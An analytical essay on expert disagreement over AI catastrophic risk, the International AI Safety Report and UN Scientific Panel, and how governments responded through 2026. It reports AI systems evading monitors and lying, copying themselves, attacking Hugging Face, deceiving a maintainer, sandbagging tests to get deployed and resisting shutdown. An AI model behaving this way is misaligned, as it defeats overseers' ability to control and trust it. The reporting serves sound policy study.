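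The sceptics and the worried group came much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in population or wellbeing. The sceptics put the probability at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast AI would change the world and whether people would have time to adapt. Participants also differed in how much weight they gave to theoretical arguments when history offers no comparable case. Misunderstanding and different forecasts for the next few years were not the main causes of the disagreement.

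The study makes experts look more divided than they are, because the researchers chose people who disagreed and most of the sceptics were generalists. But 80 hours of argument barely changed the views of careful forecasters, so a few meetings of an expert committee may not produce a consensus either, even if they are well run.

In their written reasons for the 2026 LEAP survey, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some optimists expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to take protective action before one killed a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates of that risk therefore depend partly on governments doing what the worried experts are asking for.

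### Did 2026 narrow the gap?

Opinions about timing moved in one direction. In October, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected the best AI systems to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94 per cent by September.

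Some prominent doubters of rapid AI progress changed their minds. Earlier in the year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published in November, Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. But Erdil also put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, so even this slower forecast now includes a substantial chance of very fast change.

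The most aggressive forecasts have held up fairly well too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described superintelligence arriving within a few years. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same authors, estimated that events were moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario had predicted. This is a self-assessment, but the benchmark results make it hard to dismiss.

Large panels shifted less than these individuals. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts raised their forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39, which brought the two groups closer together. However, about a quarter of all participants moved by more than a point. Fifteen per cent of participants moved up and 11 per cent moved down, so their changes partly cancelled out in the average.

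Even if experts agreed about how fast AI will advance, they would still disagree about how dangerous it is. LEAP also asked experts to suppose that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks. On that assumption, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are about five times those for slow progress, so the speed of progress greatly affects the estimates. But Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies by about 2036 at more than 10 per cent. Even if the median expert accepted the fastest timeline, that expert and Hubinger would still disagree about whether people can control the AI they build.

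Evidence on that point is beginning to appear, and it is hard to interpret. During a security test in July 2026, an AI agent attacked a real software project and used deception against the person who maintained it. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, says no harm resulted. The institute later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the agent its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make attacks less frequent, even though the agent often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

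A worried expert can take this as a small example of the predicted mechanism, in which a system pursues its task past limits it apparently understands. A sceptic can answer that the testers had left the system connected to the internet with its cyber safeguards off, and that ordinary engineering could have prevented the attack. Newer models attacked less often, which seems to favour the sceptic. But their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. LEAP's survey on catastrophic risk closed on 10 June, before the test, so it can't show whether the incident changed anyone's mind.

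## Do the international scientific reports give governments a shared picture?

Two bodies now write scientific assessments of AI for governments, as earlier panels did for ozone and climate.

The older of the two bodies produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments agreed to support after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim report came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The newer body is the UN Scientific Panel, whose 40 members took up their posts in February 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a brief on loss of control on 21 September.

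### How the wording on loss of control changed

The interim report found broad agreement that the AI systems of early 2024 were too limited to escape human control. Experts disagreed about later systems. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

The January 2025 edition described the same three camps, but the third now saw "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity", as quoted in *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a reprint of press coverage on e-mc2.gr. The change from "low" to "modest" made this middle position sound slightly more worried, but the phrase doesn't show how many experts held it. In *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the 96 contributors admitted that they "continue to disagree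 on several questions, minor and major", and hoped their work would help bring about greater consensus.

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still found that opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Policymakers therefore have to prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous".

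Most of the February analysis concerns three conditions that would make loss of control possible. An AI system would need certain abilities, such as planning over long periods, deceiving its overseers and copying itself to new computers. It would also need a tendency to use them against people's wishes. Finally, people would have to deploy it where it had enough access and authority to do damage. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement among experts to the same three points: how capable AI will become, how it will behave and where people will use it. Experts therefore disagree about whether loss of control will happen, even though they mostly agree on what it would require.

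The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, did not sort experts into camps. It states that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. The panel added that evidence was accumulating that agents already violate instructions, and that in laboratory tests some systems had ignored safety rules to avoid being shut down.

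| Published | Body | Likelihood of loss of control | AI systems at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Safety Report (interim) | Experts disagree | Too limited to pose the risk |
| January 2025 | Safety Report | Experts disagree | Unable to plan over long periods, as Bengio told the *Guardian* |
| February 2026 | Safety Report | Experts disagree "greatly" | Not capable enough, but improving |
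| July 2026 | UN Scientific Panel | No estimate, but rising as agents gain autonomy | No guarantee of obedience, and some known violations |
| September 2026 | UN Scientific Panel | No prediction of severe loss of control | All three conditions present in one real incident |

The two bodies define loss of control differently. For Bengio and colleagues, control is lost only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The September brief uses a broader definition. According to the press release that accompanied it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), loss of control means that "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". A system that escaped for a weekend before engineers caught it might meet only the second definition. A minister who read both documents could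 think that the experts had become much more alarmed, when part of the difference was in the definition.

### What later events have overtaken

The January 2025 edition was out of date before it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, which made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the report assessed its risks.

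The February 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could then reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but lost track of their progress and failed on longer ones. Five months later the UN Scientific Panel expected agents to manage tasks of days or weeks "soon", because the length of task they could handle was doubling every four to seven months. As of December 2026, leading systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best FrontierMath score the panel reported, 88 per cent, was also out of date by September, when the best score was 94 per cent.

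The most outdated part of the February edition is its description of the evidence on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers had seen only rudimentary versions of the relevant behaviour, and only in laboratories. In one experiment, a model told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done. In another, a model copied what it took to be its own code to a new server. But models could not yet reliably do everything needed to keep running on their own, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computing power.

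On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). This was two weeks after the UN panel's preliminary report. In September Bengio, speaking as the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

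The worrying behaviour therefore no longer appears only in laboratories. It is harder to assess whether Bengio and colleagues were right in February, when they judged that AI could not yet cause severe loss of control and told policymakers that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. People stopped the attack, so they did not lose control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use. But the UN Scientific Panel concluded that stopping it was no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents even today. A government that relied on the newest Safety Report would have held a noticeably calmer view of the danger than one that had read the UN panel's brief.

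### Agreement on danger, or on missing safeguards?

No engineer can guarantee that an aircraft will never crash, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't by itself show that a technology is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues explain that older safety-critical industries often have to meet measurable standards of reliability, while computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The lack of such assurances is therefore a finding about AI, not something true of all technology. But an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could accept this finding as readily as one who puts it at one in five.

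The UN Scientific Panel goes further elsewhere in its preliminary report, writing that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also thinks the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give agents more freedom to act, and that developers' growing use of AI to write AI software adds to this risk. Governments can learn from these statements that catastrophe is possible and that the risk is rising, but not how large it is. Neither body gives a probability for loss of control or a formal level of confidence of the kind IPCC authors use.

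Readers also can't easily tell who agrees with what. According to the UN panel's disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, but the preliminary report doesn't show how many of the 40 members accept the sentence about catastrophic outcomes, or whether anyone objected to it. The Safety Report cites researchers on both sides, which makes the disagreement more visible than it is in the panel's report, though the underlying opinions may be much the same.

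Some of the people who presented the preliminary report made stronger claims than it contains. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". UN News (2026) reported that António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know". That is fair if he meant that governments know the safeguards are inadequate, but an overstatement if he meant that scientists had told them how likely a catastrophe is.

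Agreement on how the harm would happen may be enough for a treaty, as it was for the Montreal Protocol, when scientists agreed on how CFCs destroy ozone but not on how much harm would result. The AI reports come close to this kind of agreement. They describe how a system could acquire the wrong goal and what else would have to go wrong for people to lose control of it, and they agree that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. The main difference is that every ozone model predicted some loss from CFCs alone, whereas a respectable minority of AI experts predicts no loss of control.

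Agreement between the two bodies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share people and sources. Bengio leads one and helps lead the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also repeatedly cites the February edition of the Safety Report, including when it explains why governments have to decide without enough evidence.

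### Who writes the reports and who approves them

Governments have much less control over the AI reports than over the IPCC's.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing experts | Nominate most candidates for author | Nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts | Appoint all 40 members through the General Assembly |
| Final say over the text | Authors, with governments for the summary | The chair and the writing team | The panel |
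| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None | None |
| Time taken | Several years | About a year | Three months for the first report |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel that gives technical feedback on the Safety Report. Outside specialists review early drafts. A group of senior researchers, the advisory panel, companies and non-profits then comment on a combined draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. Not all the governments' nominees are independent scientists. In the list that Bengio published in January 2025, Kenya's nominee worked for its technology ministry and the United Arab Emirates' nominee worked for the prime minister's office. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the report's secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute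 where Bengio works.

The UN Secretary-General recommends candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. UN officials organise the work but do not direct it, and the panel says its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

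Governments do not approve these reports, so no delegation can delete a sentence it dislikes, as several did with references to phasing out fossil fuels in the IPCC's 2022 summary. Skipping approval also makes the work faster. The UN panel wrote its first report after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, and it published its brief on the Hugging Face attack just over two months after the attack became public. An IPCC-style procedure could not keep up with AI at that pace.

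No government has accepted any of the AI reports' findings, so delegations are freer to dispute them than an IPCC summary. Ministers from Britain and India wrote friendly forewords to the February edition of the Safety Report, but a foreword doesn't commit a state to anything. The reports offer material for the consensus among states that Haas thought necessary, but no procedure for reaching it. The UN panel's first report also left governments little time to agree, because it appeared less than a week before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Geneva meeting it was supposed to inform.

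In January 2025 the list of nominating countries included both China and the United States, whose nominee was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. The February 2026 list includes China but not the United States, and Bengio and colleagues give no reason for the change. The list alone can't show whether Washington objected to the findings, to the process or to neither. The US government no longer has a formal link to the report, though many of the writers work at American universities and the UN panel has two members each from the United States and China. Its absence matters because the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the UN Scientific Panel, and China has most of the rest.

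The resolution that created the UN panel limits it to "the non-military domain", a restriction the Safety Report doesn't mention for its own work. The panel's preliminary report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and military chemical and biological misuse. The panel can assess whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army do so. The separate talks between the United States and China have covered military decisions, which the panel can't examine. In practice the boundary is already blurred. The September brief suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the panel released the brief.

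Neither body is allowed to tell governments what to do. Like the IPCC, the UN Scientific Panel has to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so it could report whether experts support a red line but could not recommend one. The panel still sometimes comes close to giving advice. It says that AI agents are a change that "demands action", that rapid international action on common standards could reduce the risks, and that a platform at the United Nations is a promising option. Bengio and colleagues kept more strictly to the limit on advice, describing methods of managing risk without choosing between them. Critics could use Bengio's signature on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* to question his neutrality as chair, though other people also write and review the reports, which limits how far his views can shape them.

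### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma", as Bengio and colleagues call it, is near the centre of both bodies' work. If governments act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt useless or harmful rules, which can be hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen first. The dilemma exists because AI systems improve within months, while researchers need longer to measure their effects and major laws usually take years to pass.

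Some existing rules use limits on the computation used to train a model, and these limits show how an early rule can become outdated. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer each time it answers a question, and a limit on training doesn't count that extra computation. A treaty that fixed such a limit could therefore miss some of the systems it was meant to cover.

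A government that waits for a clear test result may also find it harder to get one later. Evidence about most dangers gets better with time, but tests of AI may become less reliable as the systems improve. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In several experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Before answering in one such test, o3 wrote out reasoning about whether to sabotage its own performance in order to "get deployed".

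Bengio and colleagues give equal weight to the dangers of acting too early and acting too late, while the UN Scientific Panel mostly stresses the danger of acting too late, because good evidence may arrive when it can no longer be used. The panel calls this dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests harder tests that imitate real work, better incident reporting and continued monitoring after a system's release.

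Both reports list what scientists still don't know, and the lists overlap. They include how much AI would help someone without state backing to make a biological weapon, how AI will affect jobs, how long-term use of AI affects people's judgement, and whether existing methods of managing risk work. The question about managing risk creates the most difficulty for a treaty. The UN Scientific Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found that people who use them rarely measure their effects in practice, so experts often can't tell governments what a policy would achieve.

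Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before governments should require precautions. Scott Barrett's work on uncertain thresholds suggests that this gap is serious. Even if experts agreed on a threshold, it would be hard to tell whether a given model had passed it, because abilities may combine in ways that nobody understands yet. The players in Barrett's experiments didn't know where the threshold was, but they could count the chips they had contributed. Governments negotiating over AI would be unsure both where the threshold was and how close they were to it.

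### Do AI scientists form an epistemic community?

Haas defines an epistemic community as a group of experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards of proof and a policy aim. AI research as a whole clearly doesn't meet this definition, but no large discipline would. The definition is more useful for identifying what the experts who write and advise on these reports have in common, and whether a smaller group among them qualifies.

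Bengio and colleagues attribute only one shared belief to the contributors, that open scientific discussion is necessary if people are to benefit from AI and reduce its risks. Almost anyone could accept this, including people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who fears human extinction; the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest economic effects; and Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology.

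Researchers also disagree about which harms deserve attention. Some concentrate on harms that people suffer now, such as discrimination and abuse, and worry that talk of extreme risks distracts governments and flatters AI companies. Others think loss of control would be so much worse that it has to come first. The UN panel's preliminary report covers seven broad subjects, from sexual images of children to loss of control, and does not rank them. The Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 to risks from the most advanced systems, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered. Both approaches avoid the dispute, so governments can't learn from either report whether their limited diplomatic effort should go to extreme risks or present ones.

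Experts agree more about causes. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which training can give a system the wrong goal. Developers may reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate. A system may also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Experts who doubt that AI could ever escape control can still accept both results.

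This agreement did not extend to the lessons of the Hugging Face attack. The UN Scientific Panel acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but said it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this presents a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. They also accuse the panel of sidelining established rules on corporate liability, question its choice of this case and find it too opaque. Their criticism is somewhat unfair, because the panel did name the security failures, but they have identified a real difference over priorities.

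If the main cause was carelessness, national courts and regulators could deal with it by making companies pay for the damage. But a careful company could have the same accident if the main cause was the way developers train all advanced agents, and governments would then have more reason to agree on common limits in a treaty.

AI scientists are weakest on standards of proof. They have not settled how far laboratory results apply to ordinary use, and many standard tests don't measure what their designers intended. For example, when researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The errors included endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. Yet the warmer models scored about as well on standard tests as the originals. Worried experts and sceptics have no agreed rule for deciding what an alarming experiment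 proves.

This is harder to fix because AI companies hold much of the evidence. They know what data they used, which safety problems arose in development and how their unreleased models behave, but they publish only part of this. The UN Scientific Panel found that private firms produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025 and that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also commented on drafts of the Safety Report, though they had no power to change it.

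Ozone scientists had much better access to evidence, because researchers outside DuPont could measure the stratosphere themselves. AI scientists outside the AI companies may have no such access. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the victim detected it and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. If the models had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have heard about it.

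Haas's last requirement, a common policy aim, is the one the official reports can't meet, because they aren't allowed to recommend policies. Other groups have tried to set out such an aim. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) continues a project that began in 2025 with an agreed list of research priorities. The 2026 report covers how to monitor and control highly capable systems and how society could recover when they fail. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, including limiting an agent's access to what it needs, keeping records that others can check, and making sure people can interrupt it.

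This agreement is useful because experts can support the principles without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely can still want an AI agent that is easy to stop. The principles are also specific enough for regulators to borrow. But they mostly concern what researchers should study and how engineers should build systems, and an expert can support all ten while opposing any treaty that imposes a ban.

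Rishi Bommasani, who worked on both full editions of the Safety Report, has proposed a more direct way to find out what the field believes. He argues that researchers already produce and summarise evidence on AI, but that no institution forms a consensus from it. He wants NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, to do this, learning from the IPCC. A conference could ask thousands of researchers about precisely worded claims, including claims about policy, which the large surveys have neglected. But many attendees work for AI companies, and a vote would also expose any division in the field.

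The group that comes closest to Haas's definition is the senior Chinese and Western scientists who have met since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their 2024 meeting in Beijing produced the declaration on red lines that the organisers of the *Global Call* cite. The participants called for limits on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction. They have included Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, and the last three also advise the Safety Report. These scientists fear catastrophe, agree on how it could happen and share a policy aim. But they have not agreed on a test for whether a system has crossed one of their red lines, and they depend on companies for much of the evidence a test would need.

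The meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences that preceded the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Like the American arms control experts of that period, the scientists behind the Beijing declaration could influence a treaty without persuading the rest of their field, but only if ministers took their advice over that of the sceptics and the companies.

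## Did the disagreement influence what governments did?

Since 2023, ministers and diplomats have explained their positions on AI at several summits and UN meetings. If expert disagreement had held them back, some would probably have said so when they refused a commitment. Their public reasons may be incomplete or insincere, but scientific doubt is a more respectable excuse than wanting to beat a rival, so a government that could cite it had little reason not to.

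### The reasons governments gave

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models had potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they also acknowledged that nobody fully understood what these models could do, and treated this as a reason to study the risks urgently. The first international scientific report on AI safety came out six months later, so governments accepted that a catastrophe was possible before they had a joint assessment to rely on.

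The governments' plan began with building "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks. This is the best evidence in their own words that they wanted agreed science before rules. However, the rest of the plan left each country to make its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. No government promised to negotiate common limits once the science was ready, so one that wanted no limits could have signed as easily as one that was waiting for evidence.

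At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 governments, including China's, signed a joint declaration on AI. The United States and Britain refused, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The British minister Twycross (2025) wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Officially, then, Britain wanted the declaration to cover more of the dangers of AI. An outside expert quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Chatham House suggests that Britain had another motive, because the government had promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment.

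The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that his government wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". This comes close to an argument from uncertainty, since governments adopt precautionary rules before they are certain of the harm. But according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), Vance stressed the danger that excessive regulation could stifle a growing industry.

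The United States disputed the danger itself at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the US delegate rejected all attempts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI. He also described "so-called 'existential risks'", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* names Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as the main US delegate.

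Yoshua Bengio had just told the same meeting that the International AI Safety Report covered both where scientists agreed and where they differed. He urged governments to plan for loss of control even if its probability "is small" (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). In the UN's summary of the debate, no government replied that scientists should first settle how likely the danger was. Panama called for an international regulatory framework. Several African governments were more concerned about being left behind or becoming dependent on foreign technology. Algeria's foreign minister said Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data.

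The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel by consensus in August 2025. The United States did not demand a vote on the resolution, although it forced one on an unrelated text the same morning (the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). In February 2026, however, it demanded a vote on appointing the panel's 40 members and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. The US representative cited sovereignty, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and objected to any attempt to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition (the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

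This vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington was waiting for scientists to agree, since a government in that position should welcome a body whose job is to establish what they agree on. It might still distrust this particular panel, and the US representative did object to the panel "as currently constituted", but her stated reasons concerned the UN's powers rather than the experts' competence. Ukraine abstained because it suspected the expert nominated by Russia of a conflict of interest. Britain was the only government in the UN's account to raise disagreement among experts. It supported the panel and, to protect the panel's credibility, urged its members to publish rules for managing "differences of opinion".

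Eight days later, at the New Delhi summit, Kratsios said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In July, ambassadors from Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In interviews beforehand, both stressed the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it, while Bengio and Maria Ressa, who lead the UN panel, stressed catastrophic harm and the growing damage from delay (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)).

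By September 2026 the American position had hardened. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said that the country must not lose the AI race to China (RTL Today, 2026, *'I am the hoax buster'*). Nine days later, Kratsios instead told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*), an argument that doesn't depend on the worries being false.

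| Occasion | Position | Main reason given | Was scientific doubt a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU accept that catastrophe is possible | AI is changing fast and nobody fully understands it | Yes, but for urgency |
| Paris, February 2025 | Britain doesn't sign | Too little on governance and security | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | US doesn't sign | None officially; Vance objected to excessive regulation | Not directly |
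| Security Council, September 2025 | US rejects centralised global control | It would stifle innovation | US dismissed existential risk as ideology |
| General Assembly, February 2026 | US votes against the UN panel's members | Sovereignty, UN overreach and competition | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | US rejects global governance | Bureaucracy and central control | No |
| Trump's posts, September 2026 | US president rejects guardrails | The race with China | Trump denied the danger |
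| Security Council, September 2026 | US opposes new global structures | Worries about control don't justify them | No |

None of the refusals in the table cites disagreement among experts. When American officials disputed the danger, they dismissed it outright rather than pointing to a range of scientific opinion. The disagreement may still have had an effect, because officials may find it easier to dismiss a danger when some well-known scientists dismiss it too. But this is an inference from circumstances, not something governments said.

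### Did agreement come first where experts agree most?

Experts agree more about how people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons than about how AI could escape human control. If expert disagreement was what held governments back, they would probably have agreed to limit misuse first.

Governments gave misuse some priority in their declarations. At Bletchley they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar order to the Security Council in September 2026. Governments would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally build a global alert system (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

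But governments have not concluded a binding agreement on AI misuse either. Nearly three years after the Bletchley declaration, Amodei was still proposing a ban on AI-made biological weapons as a place to start. If disagreement over loss of control were the main obstacle, governments should still have been able to ban something that hardly anyone defends.

Some governments may see less need for new treaties on misuse because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits states from developing biological weapons by any method, and because the UN's new convention on cybercrime could, as Algeria told the Security Council, help protect countries against cyberattacks. Experts also still disagree about how much AI helps attackers. Finally, a ban on misuse would be hard to enforce without testing the same models, in the same laboratories, that a treaty on loss of control would cover,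 so a government that refuses inspections would oppose both. This last explanation is convincing, but it makes verification the obstacle rather than expert disagreement.

Governments' statements in September 2026 fit the prediction even less well. Xi Jinping said at the White House that AI must always be "under human control", and Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that the priority was to "retain human judgment and control". Both endorsed a principle on the subject that divides experts most. The principle is vague enough to cover control of a drone as well as control of a superintelligence, which may be why it was popular. If diplomats can agree on a vague principle while experts disagree, the difficulty comes in turning it into an obligation.

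The United States and China have made some progress on measures that don't require them to agree about risks. In September they decided to hold talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, though they used different names for the subject. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese government on "AI incidents". An incident channel is useful whether the next incident is a cyberattack or a runaway system, and it requires very little of either side. This resembles the test ban and the first ozone protocol, in which governments accepted the less demanding measures first.

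### Do governments that support the science accept limits?

A government that trusts the scientific reports should be more willing to accept limits than one that doesn't. The United States fits this prediction. It voted against the UN panel's members and no longer nominates anyone to advise on the Safety Report, and it opposes global governance of AI more openly than any other large country.

Governments that support the reports are much less consistent. Of the six AI powers that did not sign the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, only the United States had voted against the UN panel. Britain helps run the Safety Report, and ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to it, but neither country signed the call. China didn't sign either, although it nominates an adviser to the report and has urged other countries to reach a consensus on governing AI. Even if all 21 signatories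 had voted for the panel, they would make up fewer than one in five of its 117 supporters. This comparison is only a rough guide, because some governments may not have signed because they disliked the wording or weren't invited.

Britain shows that a government can accept the science without wanting a treaty. At the September 2025 debate, its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, described superintelligence as "on the horizon" and praised the Safety Report. He called for "resilience", meaning learning to use AI and embedding it safely in society, but did not propose any international limits.

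Governments can also support a report without committing to its findings. A country may have voted for the UN panel only because it wanted a say in the discussions. China asked the panel to treat helping poorer countries build their AI capacity as a "core issue". Many of the panel's supporters may have been thinking more about this than about catastrophic risk.

The United States is a better comparison because its position changed while the science stayed much the same. In November 2023, under President Biden, it endorsed the statement that AI could cause catastrophic harm. By February 2025, under President Trump, it was objecting to precaution. Over the same period, the Safety Report's wording on loss of control became a little more alarming, so if American policy had followed the experts, it would have become slightly more cautious. The election explains the change far better than expert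 opinion does.

Biden's government did not seek a treaty either. According to Chatham House, its executive order of October 2023 placed few binding constraints on AI developers and emphasised innovation and investment. The administration had publicly accepted that catastrophe was possible, yet it chose not to impose strict limits on American companies. Uncertainty about the odds could have been one reason. The industry's economic value is at least as plausible an explanation, and the declaration gives no evidence for one over the other.

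### Did firmer reports change governments' positions?

When the UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, UN News reported that António Guterres told governments "do not wait". His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the report gave decision-makers a shared scientific language. Bengio and his colleagues had written more firmly than the Safety Report did about the lack of reliable safeguards, so if such reports persuade governments, their positions should have changed afterwards.

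Some governments did shift, but most of the visible change came in September, after several other shocks. OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him. Share prices fell. The UN panel's brief on loss of control came out on 21 September, and two days later Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council.

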